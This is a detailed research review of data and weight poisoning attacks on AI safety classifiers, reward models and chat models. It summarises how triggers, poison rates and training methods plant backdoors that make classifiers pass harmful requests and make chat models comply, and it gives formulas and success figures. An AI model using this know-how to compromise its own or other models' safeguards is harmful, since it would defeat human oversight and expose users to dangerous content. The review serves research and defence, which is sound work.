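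The backdoor changed how the classifier represented harmful prompts internally, as well as its final answer. At each layer, the researchers subtracted the average activations for safe prompts from those for unsafe prompts, which gave a direction from "safe" to "unsafe". They then measured how far other prompts lay along it. In the later layers, adding the trigger to harmful prompts moved them towards the safe side, while adding random text of the same length left them on the unsafe side. The researchers tested only one poisoned classifier, and the results don't explain why the training had this effect.

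The backdoor does not depend on the generating model, since the researchers could also install it by putting poisoned examples directly into the training set at the same 1% rate. For Llama Guard 4, this raised the false negative rate on jailbreaks to between 94% and 100% but lowered it on plainly harmful queries to about 62%. The same method installed the backdoor in Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller Meta classifier with 86 million parameters. That test bypassed the submission system, so it does not show that an outsider could deliver the poison to Prompt Guard 2.

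The 96% figure probably overstates what an attacker would gain against a complete system. It applies to plain requests, most of which a well-trained chat model would refuse. The rates for jailbreaks submitted through the full system were generally lower and more variable. For example, with the short writing-style trigger, none of the jailbreaks written in code got through. The experiment also scored only the classifier's verdict and did not measure whether adding the trigger would make a jailbreak less effective against the chat model.

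### Screening the submissions

The researchers tested two defences. The first was a language model that inspected each submission before the generating model used it. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. It missed 24.1% of the poisoned submissions from the version of the attack that was hardest to detect.

At these rates, the attack would take more work. If each attempt had an independent 10.3% chance of passing, an attacker would need about 175 submissions to get 18 accepted, and a developer who tracked rejections would have many chances to notice. But a rejected submission may contain a jailbreak that works, so discarding it could leave a real weakness unfixed. Removing only the suspicious part proved difficult. It left nothing in 35% of detected cases and left traces of the injected instructions in 56%.

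The second defence replaced the generating model with Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injection. In the attack on questions about professional law, the false positive rate fell from 98% to 0%. The researchers report this result only for that attack, so it is not direct evidence that the defence would stop the backdoor, although the backdoor submissions also relied on prompt injection.

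The researchers warn that both defences faced fixed, handwritten attacks. An adaptive attacker would study the defence and revise the submissions until some got through. Others have already broken SecAlign and several detectors this way. The researchers also believe automated attacks could eventually hijack any generating model. Their experiments don't test that, but it would be unwise to rely on the 0% figure against an attacker who can keep trying.

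Checking the generated examples looks more promising, since the poisoned ones are harmless queries labelled as jailbreaks. A second model could discard any variant that doesn't ask for something harmful. The researchers mention such filters but don't report testing one. They worry that a strict filter would also remove unusual variants that help the classifier recognise new attacks. That would be a real drawback, but perhaps an acceptable one if the alternative is a classifier that an outsider can retrain.

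The precautions Bursztein recommends for spam filters would help in some cases. One is to limit how much of the training data can come from a small group of users. Rapid response makes this difficult because it is designed to learn from very few examples. Another is to compare the old and new classifiers on the same traffic before release. This should reveal a sudden rise in false positives if the targeted queries are common enough to appear in the sample. It would probably miss the backdoor, because ordinary messages that contain the trigger are usually harmless and the classifier correctly passes them.

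### If the chat model learned from the same jailbreaks

A developer who has collected new jailbreaks might reasonably use them to train the chat model as well, so that it refuses similar requests. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar practice for a browser agent, in which OpenAI trains the agent on newly discovered attacks and uses the same discoveries to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. Most of the attacks come from OpenAI's own automated attacker, but the company says it can also imitate techniques it sees outsiders use. It does not say that the same examples train both the agent and a classifier, and it reports no poisoning.

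*Rapid Poison* trained only classifiers, so any effect on a chat model is an inference. The false positive attack would probably carry over if the developer automatically paired every "jailbreak" with a refusal. The chat model would then train on, for example, harmless legal questions followed by refusals, and it would likely begin to refuse such questions. Both the classifier and the chat model would then block legitimate users.

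For the backdoor, the same pairing would train the chat model to refuse queries that lack the feature, while its ordinary training data contained helpful answers to queries that have it. The model might then associate the feature with answering, just as the classifier associates it with safety. One poisoned collection could therefore help compromise both systems together. The attacker would not need to write training targets for either system, because the developer would give any example in the jailbreak collection an "unsafe" label for the classifier and a refusal for the chat model.

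This would probably work less well on the chat model. Its earlier safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests whether or not the feature is present, and the poisoned examples contain no harmful answers for it to imitate. Learning that a feature makes refusal less likely is also a weaker lesson than learning to comply with a dangerous request. And if another model wrote a suitable response to each example, instead of a fixed refusal being used, it would probably answer the harmless queries. That would remove the poison from the chat model's data but leave it in the classifier's. Over-refusal in both systems therefore seems considerably more likely than joint compromise.

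Preference data are a clearer example of one dataset serving two purposes, because developers can train both a reward model and a chat model on the same comparisons (see "One poisoned preference dataset, a reward model and a chat model").

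## One poisoned preference dataset, a reward model and a chat model

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) is the closest published test of joint compromise. Rando and Tramèr poisoned one preference dataset and measured the effect on both a reward model and the chat model that learned from it. Poisoning 0.5% of the data made the reward model favour harmful answers when the trigger was present. The chat model became harmful only at about 5%. A reward model does a different job from a deployed safety classifier, so the result applies only partly to classifiers.

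### From preference pairs to a chat model

Each record in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two answers, and a note of which answer a human annotator preferred. Developers train the reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. If *r*(*p*, *a*) is the score for answer *a* to prompt *p*, the loss on one record is

loss = −log *σ*( *r*(*p*, preferred) − *r*(*p*, rejected) )

where *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores much higher than the other, and large when it scores much lower. Only the difference matters, so no particular score means "safe".

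The chat model then writes its own answers to the same prompts, and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning adjusts the chat model to increase

average of *r*(*p*, *a*) − *β* × (distance from the starting model)

The second term is a penalty that keeps the chat model's answers from drifting too far from those it gave before this stage, and *β* sets its strength. (Rando and Tramèr also included a term that preserves general abilities.)

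The attacker is one of the annotators, who writes harmful prompts containing a trigger and marks the more harmful of the two answers as preferred. The attacker doesn't write the answers and can't influence the scores during reinforcement learning. But the developer reuses the prompts at that stage, so the trigger appears again.

To simulate this, Rando and Tramèr took the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, added a trigger to some of the prompts and swapped the labels on the answers to those prompts. They used Llama-2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, including the poisoned ones, and then trained both the reward model and the chat model from the result. The two therefore shared starting weights as well as data. Rando and Tramèr say that the attack also works if the data for this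 first stage is clean.

### Half a percent for the reward model

Accuracy here is the share of about 2,200 test pairs for which the reward model gave the human-preferred answer the higher score.

| Poison rate | Poisoned pairs | 7 billion, no trigger | 7 billion, with trigger | 13 billion, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
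| 1% | about 430 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 74.0% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

An accuracy below 50% means that the reward model scores the harmful answer higher than the harmless one in most pairs. Accuracy can't fall near zero, because human annotators often disagree about these pairs and even a clean reward model matches them only about 74% of the time. A model that reversed all its judgements would therefore score about 26%. If right and wrong judgements are equally likely to flip, the smaller model reversed about 65% of them at a 0.5% poison rate and about 95% at 5%, so adding more poison beyond 5% could have little further effect.

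Accuracy without the trigger did not fall, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor. Six other triggers worked about as well. At the lowest poisoning rate, choosing the most harmful conversations to poison gave the attacker no advantage. Accuracy with the trigger fell to 49.1%, compared with 42.5% when the conversations were chosen at random.

### Five percent for the chat model

To test the chat models, Rando and Tramèr collected answers to 224 prompts with and without the trigger, and scored them with a clean reward model. They removed the trigger before scoring so that only the answers could affect the scores. The backdoor appeared at a 5% poison rate in both model sizes and was stronger at 10%. Rando and Tramèr report average scores, not the share of harmful answers, so their result can't be converted into a compliance rate like the one in the worked example of joint compromise.

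The backdoor worked on topics that the poisoned data did not cover. Rando and Tramèr attributed this to reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning alone on the poisoned answers did not have the same effect. That may be true of their setup but not in general, since Hughes and colleagues later used fine-tuning alone to make models comply with unfamiliar harmful requests.

The chat models' average score on prompts without the trigger changed little as the poison rate rose. But in Rando and Tramèr's published sample conversations, the models with 10% poison answered untriggered prompts with only an ellipsis. A reward model may well score such a reply as harmless, but a user would notice something wrong.

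### Why the chat model needs more poison

The reward model learns directly from the attacker's labels and only has to rank two existing answers. The chat model has to produce a harmful answer before reinforcement learning can make such answers more likely. If it nearly always refuses, the poisoned reward model rarely has a harmful answer to reward.

The size of the reward matters too. Leaving out the term for general abilities, and supposing that all harmful answers get one score and all harmless answers another, the chat model that best satisfies the training objective has

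odds of a harmful answer = starting odds × exp(*Δ* / *β*)

where *Δ* is how much higher the reward model scores harmful answers. Suppose the chat model starts out harmful 1% of the time. If *Δ* is twice *β*, the harmful share rises to only about 7%, even though the reward model ranks every harmful answer first. If *Δ* is six times *β*, the share rises to about 80%. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it can collapse while *Δ* is still small. Rando and Tramèr found that the reward model became more confident in its reversed judgements as the poison rate rose, which fits this account, although they did not test it. They suggest instead that this kind of training resists poison because it already has to cope with noisy labels. That doesn't explain the gap very well, because the reward model trained on the same noisy labels and failed at 0.5%.

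More reinforcement learning also helped the attacker. At a 3% poison rate, the backdoor failed after one pass through the prompts but succeeded after two, though it was weaker than the one from a single pass at 5%. The chat model encountered the trigger about 2,550 times in two passes at 3% and about 2,130 times in one pass at 5%, so the number of encounters can't be all that matters. Rando and Tramèr infer that the poison rate matters more than the absolute number. But the reward model in the 3% run had also trained on fewer poisoned pairs, and the dataset size never changed, so this experiment, like *PoisonBench*, can't separate the effects of rate and number.

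Rando and Tramèr lowered the 5% threshold for reinforcement learning to 3% by poisoning only prompts about murder, but the backdoor worked poorly on other subjects. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used the same Anthropic data and kind of training but poisoned only violent requests. With 1% poison, two newer models gave harmful answers to 60% to 63% of violent requests that contained a trigger from training. They also gave harmful answers to 22% to 24% of normal inputs, so the backdoor probably did not cause all of the harm. The narrower target may explain much of the difference from Rando and Tramèr's results, but the models and the measure of success also differed. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which reviews research on backdoors, cites work in which 0.5% poison in alignment training was enough to cause harmful behaviour.

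A chat model can be about as easy to poison as a judge when each trains directly on the output the attacker wants. Souly and colleagues needed about 30 poisoned examples to make a chat model comply with most triggered requests, and Bowers and colleagues needed 32 to backdoor a classifier. The large gap between chat models and judges appears when the chat model has to learn from another model's scores.

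### Preference training without a reward model

Developers can also skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chat model on the preference pairs themselves. It uses the same loss as a reward model but replaces the score with

*r*(*p*, *a*) = *β* × log( probability of *a* now / probability of *a* before this training )

The chat model therefore learns to rank answers and to write them with the same weights, so any difference between its rankings and its written answers can't come from a separate judge.

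Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, tested this with HH-RLHF and a 10% poison rate. Their main experiments used fine-tuning. The attacks were designed both to plant a backdoor and to raise the model's benchmark scores, giving developers a reason to adopt the poisoned data. In the DPO test, any prompt about artificial intelligence triggered the backdoor, which made the model express a negative view of AI without being asked.

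| | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs where the model finds the attacker's answer more probable, before DPO | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| The same, after DPO | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| New triggered prompts where the model shows the backdoor, before DPO | 1% | 1% |
| The same, after DPO | 30% | 7% |

Both models learned the poisoned preference almost perfectly but acted on it much less often. By comparison, fine-tuning gave attack success rates of 82% to 100% across 30 combinations of task, model and attack scenario, though for different behaviours. Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO has a weaker effect because it only has to make one answer more probable than the other. Any particular paragraph is extremely improbable because a model could write so many others, so an attacker's answer can become a thousand times more probable than its rival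 and still almost never appear.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Wu and colleagues measured the preference on pairs from the training set and the behaviour on new prompts, so some of the gap could come from memorising the training pairs rather than from a difference between ranking and writing. Checking the preference on new pairs would help settle this. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

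Dutta and colleagues found that DPO could install a much stronger backdoor. With only 1% poison, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to about 70% of violent requests that contained a trigger from training. They also fine-tuned the model on poisoned data before DPO, whereas Wu and colleagues started from public models fine-tuned on clean data. If a model has already learned to write the attacker's kind of answer, it probably takes much less preference training to make that answer common. A poisoned preference dataset is therefore more dangerous when its preferred answers are also used for fine-tuning.

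### Rewards from an automatic check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with automatic checks in mathematics or coding. These checks don't learn, so an attacker can't poison them through training data. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) still installed a compliance backdoor by poisoning only the prompts. They designed the prompts so that the model could earn the reward for a correct answer while complying with a harmful request, but earned nothing if it refused.

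The researchers added 200 poisoned prompts, or about 2% on average, to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics, the attack success rate rose from 13.9% to 67.1%, and across five models and three subjects the final rates ranged from about 61% to 76%. An attack counted as successful if any of eight attempts produced a harmful answer, so these rates overstate the chance of success with a single request. The same number of poisoned prompts worked about equally well when the researchers varied the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues found much the same for other kinds of training.

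The trigger is a long set of instructions and might have worked as an ordinary jailbreak, but most of its effect came from training on the poisoned data. On one set of harmful requests, the trigger raised the success rate from 17% to 21% in the original model. In the poisoned model, the success rate with the trigger was 72%.

Guo and colleagues also compared this method with fine-tuning and with Rando and Tramèr's attack. Fine-tuning was the most efficient, needing only about 50 poisoned examples to match their own method's results. Rando and Tramèr's attack, which works through a learned reward model, was the hardest and had the lowest success rates, because the poison has to change the reward model enough to change the chat model. The comparison is rough because the three methods used different triggers and training data, but it agrees with Rando and Tramèr's finding that much of the poison's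 effect is lost between the two models.

The experiment also shows that a chat model can acquire a backdoor while the system that scores it works as intended. Such an attack would not spread to a safety classifier unless the developer also used the poisoned prompts to train the classifier.

### A reward model is upstream, a classifier alongside

In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the poison reaches the chat model through the reward model, so the attack works only if the reward model fails first. Developers usually stop using the reward model after training. A deployed safety classifier normally plays no part in training the chat model, so both are compromised together only if the classifier learns its own backdoor with the same trigger.

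The classifier's task also differs from the reward model's. An attack only has to make the reward model rank a harmful answer above a harmless one, but it has to make the classifier score the harmful exchange below a fixed threshold. A reward model that prefers harmful answers 57% of the time is badly compromised as a source of training scores, but a classifier with an equally weak backdoor might still block most harmful exchanges.

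In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an arrangement closer to deployment, where the judge is a language model that scores a finished chat model's answers from 1 to 5 and plays no part in training it. They fine-tuned the chat model to put a trigger in every answer, and trained the judge to give top marks to answers containing that trigger. When the attacker had full control over the judge's data and poisoned 10% of it, the chat model's average score rose from 1.5 to 4.9. The same trigger therefore compromised both models, but through two separate datasets, each poisoned for its own purpose. The chat model's backdoor only made it produce the trigger, not comply with harmful requests.

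In a separate test, the same researchers poisoned 10% of a toxicity classifier's training data, and the classifier then passed most toxic prompts that contained the trigger (89% in the paper's abstract, 82.9% in its main text). Neither experiment measured the effect of a single poisoned labelled dataset on both a chat model and its safety classifier.

### One poisoned record and three ways to label it

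The result of such an experiment would depend largely on where the classifier's labels come from. Suppose an attacker adds records to a public safety dataset, each with a harmful request containing a trigger, an answer that complies, and the label "safe". A developer fine-tunes a chat model on the requests and answers, and a classifier on the requests, answers and labels. The table follows one such record through three cases. Its entries are predictions based on the experiments above, since nobody has compared the cases directly.

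| Who labels the record for the classifier | Label | What the chat model learns | What the classifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, the developer copies the dataset's label | Safe | To comply when the trigger is present | To pass exchanges with the trigger |
| A clean labeller | Unsafe | To comply, unless the developer also uses the new label to remove the record | To flag exchanges with the trigger |
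| A labeller with a backdoor for the same trigger | Safe | To comply when the trigger is present | To pass exchanges with the trigger |

**Copied labels** are the simplest case for the attacker. Each record supplies the target for both models, so the attacker needs only enough records for whichever model is harder to poison. If the counts from Souly and colleagues and from Bowers and colleagues held here, a few dozen records might be enough.

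**Fresh labels from a clean labeller** can lead the classifier to treat the trigger as a sign of danger, because the trigger now appears only in unsafe training examples. The formula that SpamBayes uses for suspicious words illustrates this with a score from 0 (strongest evidence of safety) to 1 (strongest evidence of danger). Suppose the classifier has 5,000 safe examples, 5,000 unsafe ones and 100 poisoned records. The trigger scores 0 if all 100 carry the label "safe", and 1 if a clean labeller marks them all "unsafe". If the labeller wrongly marks 10 of them as "safe", the score is still about 0.9. A language model doesn't score words separately like this, but the labels would push it in the same direction.

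Bowers and colleagues' counter-examples offer some experimental support. Correctly labelled requests containing text similar to the trigger made the backdoor much harder to install, and correctly labelled examples containing the exact trigger should make it at least as hard.

The chat model is still compromised if the developer relabels only the classifier's data. In the worked example, 4.5% of triggered requests got through when only the chat model had the backdoor. If training on the relabelled records cut the classifier's miss rate on triggered requests from 5% to 1%, that share would fall to 0.9%. The improvement might be smaller in practice, because a classifier that already classifies the requests as harmful would learn little from them. If the trigger is an ordinary phrase, the classifier might also start to block harmless messages that contain it.

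Relabelling also fails to stop an attacker who can predict what an honest labeller will do. The attacker could put the trigger in harmless requests, which the labeller will correctly mark "safe". The trigger would then appear only in safe examples, and every label would be correct. Tong and colleagues tested a version of this on their judge by adding the trigger only to answers that already had top marks. The chat model's score rose by 20%, far less than when the attacker controlled the labels. Clean labels therefore seem to weaken the attack considerably but not eliminate it.

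The equivalent precaution for preference data is to have one person write the prompt and another rank the answers. Rando and Tramèr mention this option, but note that Anthropic got good results by having the same person do both when it collected the dataset.

**Fresh labels from a compromised labeller** would recreate the attacker's labels. They could do more damage than copying the old labels, because the labeller would mark any triggered record "safe", including records that arrived with a correct label. A developer who compared the old and new labels would find that they agreed, and might take this as confirmation that the data were sound. If the labeller's backdoor had a different trigger, however, the labeller would mark these records correctly, as a clean one would.

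In Rando and Tramèr's reinforcement learning stage, the poisoned reward model acts as a compromised labeller, scoring new answers written by the chat model. With between 0.5% and 4% of the preference data poisoned, the reward model was already unreliable on text containing the trigger, but the chat model trained on its scores stayed mostly harmless. More of the poison's effect would probably carry over to a safety classifier trained on a compromised labeller's labels, because the classifier learns directly from them and doesn't have to discover the behaviour by trial. The same problem arises whenever a language model labels or selects training data (see "Poison carried by data that models write or screen for each other").

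### Safety datasets that serve both purposes

Researchers use the same public safety datasets to train different kinds of system. WildGuardMix is a moderation dataset of 92,000 examples, and its makers trained a guard model, WildGuard, on it. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combined WildGuardMix with a second safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, to obtain about 102,000 preference pairs, and trained reward models on them. A poisoned record in WildGuardMix could therefore reach both a guard model and, through a reward model, a chat model.

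BeaverTails, a collection of requests and answers with human safety labels, is the main training source for the guard model in *ThinkGuard* (2025). The developers kept the dataset's labels, used other language models to write explanations of them, and trained the guard model on both. This is close to the case of copied labels, except that the explanations could expose a false label or reinforce it. If a language model is asked to explain why an openly harmful exchange is "safe", its explanation might contradict the label, or it might contain an invented justification that makes the guard model more likely to learn the label. *ThinkGuard* did not involve poisoned data, so it is unknown which outcome is more likely.

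HH-RLHF is used just as widely to train chat models. Rando and Tramèr, Dutta and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all used it for this, and Rando and Tramèr trained both their reward model and their chat model on it.

These examples show that research projects share datasets, but not that any company has trained a chat model and the classifier guarding it on the same labelled records. Commercial developers rarely publish enough detail to tell. The experiments on these datasets also don't show one poisoned dataset compromising both models. Shi and colleagues reversed the labels on the preference pairs that did most to teach safety, and the resulting reward models scored much worse on safety but about the same on ordinary conversation. The researchers used no trigger and did not train a guard model on the altered data. Testing both systems would not need a large budget, since the datasets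 are public and the poisoned models in most of these studies have 13 billion parameters or fewer.

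## Safety classifiers fine-tuned from a poisoned base model

Developers usually build a safety classifier by fine-tuning an existing language model, so the classifier starts training with any backdoor already in that model's weights. No published experiment appears to have poisoned pretraining data and then tested a safety classifier built on the resulting model, and Bowers and colleagues left that question to future work. Older experiments show that backdoors can pass through shared weights into classifiers, including toxicity detectors. But the attackers in those experiments controlled the weights directly, which gave them much more power than planting text on the web would.

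### Where safety classifiers come from

The table lists some recent safety classifiers and the models their developers started from.

| Safety classifier | Starting model | Type of starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion parameters) | Llama 4 Scout, cut down in size | Base model |
| Generative Qwen3Guard (0.6, 4 and 8 billion) | Qwen3 | Chat model |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 and 120 billion) | gpt-oss models of the same sizes | Chat model |
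| Anthropic's first constitutional classifier prototype | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chat model |
| Second-stage classifier in Anthropic's newer system | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Chat model |

According to its model card, Meta designed the classifier *Llama-Guard-4-12B* to work alongside a language model and to support the text and images that Llama 4 models accept. If a developer pairs it with a Llama 4 chat model, the two will probably have related weights. Meta also warns that the classifier's pretraining data may limit its judgement. This warning concerns ordinary gaps in knowledge, but a backdoor could pass from the base model to the classifier in the same way.

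The type of starting model affects which backdoors a classifier could inherit. Llama Guard 4 shares only pretraining with the Llama 4 chat models, so poison in their later training data can't reach it through the weights. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) both describe classifiers fine-tuned from post-trained models. Those classifiers could also inherit a backdoor from poisoned post-training data, the only kind of data researchers have so far used to plant backdoors that make a model reliably comply with harmful requests. Starting from a chat model saves work because the model already follows instructions, but it gives an attacker another stage of training to poison.

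Changing the model's structure may also remove part of a backdoor. Llama 4 Scout is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain one shared sub-network, called an expert, and sixteen others, and a small router chooses among the sixteen for each token. To get a smaller classifier, Meta deleted the routers and all the routed experts, kept the shared expert, and fine-tuned what remained without any more pretraining. If Scout had a backdoor, its survival would depend on which parts of the network stored it, but nobody has tested this.

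In some research, a guard model and a model it protects also have related weights. *PGuard* (2026), which compares several guard models, lists Qwen3-8B both as a model to protect and as the base of one of the guards, Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B. The comparison did not involve poisoned data.

### The argument for a shared weakness

The strongest form of the argument for joint compromise is that poisoned pretraining text would give a backdoor to every model a developer builds from the poisoned base. If a harmful request contained the trigger, the chat model would comply and the classifier would return "safe". The attacker would not need to tamper with the fine-tuning data for either model.

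A weaker form seems more plausible, in which poisoned pretraining data only makes a classifier easier to poison later. Pretraining mostly gives a model knowledge and internal representations, the patterns of activation that stand for particular concepts. Post-training determines much of how the model uses them. An attacker could seed the pretraining data with stories or articles about a monitoring system that becomes permissive when it sees a certain signal. The base model would learn about such systems without behaving like one. If the attacker later poisoned a classifier built on it, each mislabelled example would only have to connect the trigger to a concept the classifier had already learned, so the attacker might need fewer examples, or less obvious ones. The same pretraining data could also make the chat model easier to poison, in which case one campaign would weaken both systems.

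*Rapid Poison* offers some support for this. References to a series of novels worked as a trigger in Llama Guard 4 even though the safe training data hardly mentioned the novels, presumably because the classifier had learned about them in pretraining. But that knowledge came from ordinary text, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could plant a useful concept.

An attack that needed fewer poisoned examples would be harder to discover. In Bowers and colleagues' largest training set, a reviewer who read 1,000 examples would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one of the 32 poisoned ones. If poisoning the base model during pretraining reduced the number needed to eight, a hypothetical figure, the chance would fall to 22%.

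This remains a conjecture. It is unclear how much of a base model's representation survives fine-tuning into a classifier, and whether an attacker could exploit what remains. Researchers could test both by fine-tuning classifiers from a clean base model and a poisoned one, then comparing how many mislabelled examples are needed to compromise each classifier.

Under the weaker argument, the attacker still has to poison the fine-tuning data for each system. For a classifier like the one Bowers and colleagues studied, that probably requires an insider. The strong form would have to be true for someone to compromise both systems by publishing web pages and waiting.

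### Toxicity and spam detectors built on edited weights

The best evidence that a classifier can inherit a backdoor comes from *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020). At the time, developers commonly built text classifiers by downloading BERT, a small language model from Google, and fine-tuning it on their own labelled examples. Kurita, Michel and Neubig considered an attacker who publishes a tampered copy of the weights, perhaps as a version specialised for some subject, which a developer then fine-tunes on clean data. In Fendley and colleagues' terms, this is model poisoning, not data poisoning.

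Kurita and colleagues tested attacks that used rare words as triggers on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, detecting toxic messages, and detecting spam. In the last two, the attacker wanted messages containing a trigger to pass as harmless, which is also what an attacker wants from a safety classifier.

They compared three ways of preparing the weights. The plain method trains BERT on a labelled dataset in which half the examples are poisoned. The second adds a penalty that discourages conflict between the backdoor and the developer's later training. If *g*₁ is the gradient of the backdoor loss and *g*₂ the gradient of the loss on clean data, the attacker minimises

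backdoor loss + *λ* × max(0, −*g*₁ · *g*₂)

The penalty applies only when *g*₁ · *g*₂ is negative, because a clean update then weakens the backdoor, as in the approximation that Zhan and colleagues later used. The constant *λ* sets the penalty's strength. The third method also replaces the trigger words' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each word when it enters the network) with an average of the embeddings of words typical of harmless messages.

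The table shows the share of toxic messages that the fine-tuned classifier called non-toxic after the attacker added a trigger.

| Data available to the attacker | Developer's fine-tuning | Plain method | With penalty | With penalty and new embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own dataset | Standard | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| A different toxicity dataset | Standard | 74.2% | 80.4% | 96.7% |
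| A toxicity dataset from Twitter | Standard | 79.5% | 87.1% | 100% |
| The developer's own dataset | Higher learning rate, smaller batches | 56.7% | 64.2% | 100% |
| A different toxicity dataset | Higher learning rate, smaller batches | 57.1% | 65.0% | 81.7% |
| A toxicity dataset from Twitter | Higher learning rate, smaller batches | 49.6% | 66.7% | 91.3% |

A classifier built from clean weights labeled 7.3% of the same messages non-toxic after standard fine-tuning and 13.9% after more aggressive fine-tuning. The backdoored classifiers did about as well as clean ones on ordinary messages, so a developer would have had no obvious reason to suspect them.

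The plain method is the most relevant to data poisoning because it only involves training on poisoned examples. When the attacker had to guess what the developer's toxicity data looked like, the backdoor still worked on about 50% to 80% of toxic messages after clean fine-tuning. The method was less dependable on the film review classifier. When the researchers prepared that classifier with one set of reviews and fine-tuned it on another, the attack succeeded only 14.5% of the time, though it succeeded 100% of the time with two other sets.

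Spam was harder to get through. With the full method, the classifier passed about 58% of triggered spam, without much effect on ordinary email. With the plain method, it passed 97%, but its score on ordinary email fell from 99 to 41 out of 100. Kurita and colleagues suspect that a trigger had trouble outweighing the obvious signs of spam in their dataset, such as repeated mentions of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes. A detailed request for help with a weapon may be just as obvious to a modern safety classifier, in which case an inherited backdoor would have to be strong to let it through.

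Rare triggers survive fine-tuning partly because it changes a word's embedding mainly when the word appears in the training data. The embedding of an absent word stays almost as the attacker left it. But rarity can make a trigger easier to detect. Kurita and colleagues added each word in the vocabulary to sample messages and counted how often the label changed. In the toxicity and film review classifiers, the triggers stood out as rare words with an unusually strong effect. This search is practical for single words but not for phrases or long random strings, because there are too many to try.

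The experiment shows that a "this is harmless" backdoor in a model's weights can survive clean fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that planted text can put one there. Even with the plain method, the attacker used labelled toxicity data, poisoned half of it and decided when to stop training. Someone who plants text in a pretraining corpus can't do any of that, and the two other methods need direct access to the weights.

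### A backdoor that breaks many classifiers

*BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) tested an attack that does not require the attacker to know what the developer will build. The researchers continued pretraining BERT, which learns by predicting missing words, on a mixture of clean and poisoned Wikipedia text. In the poisoned sentences, they inserted a rare trigger word and replaced the correct answer with a random word. They then fine-tuned the poisoned model on clean data for ten tasks, none of which was detecting toxic or harmful content.

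This is closer to poisoned pretraining, because the model learned the backdoor from unlabelled text through the ordinary pretraining task. But the attacker was again the company that releases the model, so it could keep training until the backdoor worked.

Triggers made most of the classifiers close to useless. Accuracy on triggered film reviews was 51.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 92.2% for a classifier built from clean BERT. On a task with three possible labels, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 33.0%, also about the level of guessing. Without the trigger, accuracy on film reviews was as good as before, and on most tasks it dropped by about 1% or less.

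However, the attacker did not choose which wrong answer the classifier gave. In a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the classifier identified none of the matching pairs when the trigger was present, so it was probably giving nearly every pair the same label. Which label a classifier falls back on seems to depend on its fine-tuning. The attacker would have to experiment on the finished system to find out whether the trigger made a safety classifier call everything "safe", as the attacker wanted, or "unsafe", which would block the attacker.

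Even random verdicts from the classifier would help an attacker who had a working backdoor in the chat model. In the worked example of joint compromise, 4.5% of triggered requests got through when only the chat model was compromised. If the trigger also made the classifier pass half of all harmful exchanges, 45% would get through, assuming independent failures. But both systems would be built on the same damaged weights, so a trigger that disrupted how the classifier processes text would probably disrupt the chat model too. The chat model might then produce nonsense instead of a useful harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem, as their compliance trigger often made models incoherent.

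Chen and colleagues also tried a variant that used antonyms instead of random words as the wrong answers. The backdoor did not carry over to the classifier, whose accuracy on triggered film reviews was 92.3%, about the same as without poisoning. The researchers suggest that words with opposite meanings appear in much the same contexts, so BERT could learn to prefer the antonym without changing how it represented the sentence. They do not report how well BERT learned this version of the backdoor, so it may not have learned it at all. If their explanation is right, a base model can have a backdoor that has no effect on a classifier built from it, because the classifier inherits the base model's way of representing text and the trigger does not change that representation.

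### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

In both experiments, the backdoor was active before the developer began fine-tuning, so a careful developer might have found it by testing the downloaded weights. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that becomes active only after fine-tuning. The attacker is again a company that releases tampered weights, but the classifiers are image classifiers built from CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with text.

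The attacker repeatedly simulates a few steps of the developer's future fine-tuning, using a public collection of images as a substitute for the developer's private data. The weights and the trigger, a faint pattern added to the image, are then adjusted to minimise

attack loss after simulated fine-tuning + *λ*₁ × ordinary loss after simulated fine-tuning + *λ*₂ × difference from the clean model before fine-tuning

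where *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the importance of the second and third terms. The first term makes the backdoor work in the finished classifier, the second keeps that classifier accurate, and the third makes the released model behave like a clean one.

In the main tests, on five image collections, the trigger worked less than 1% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 99% afterwards. Seven detection methods found nothing wrong. The attack still succeeded 96.5% of the time when all the weights were fine-tuned.

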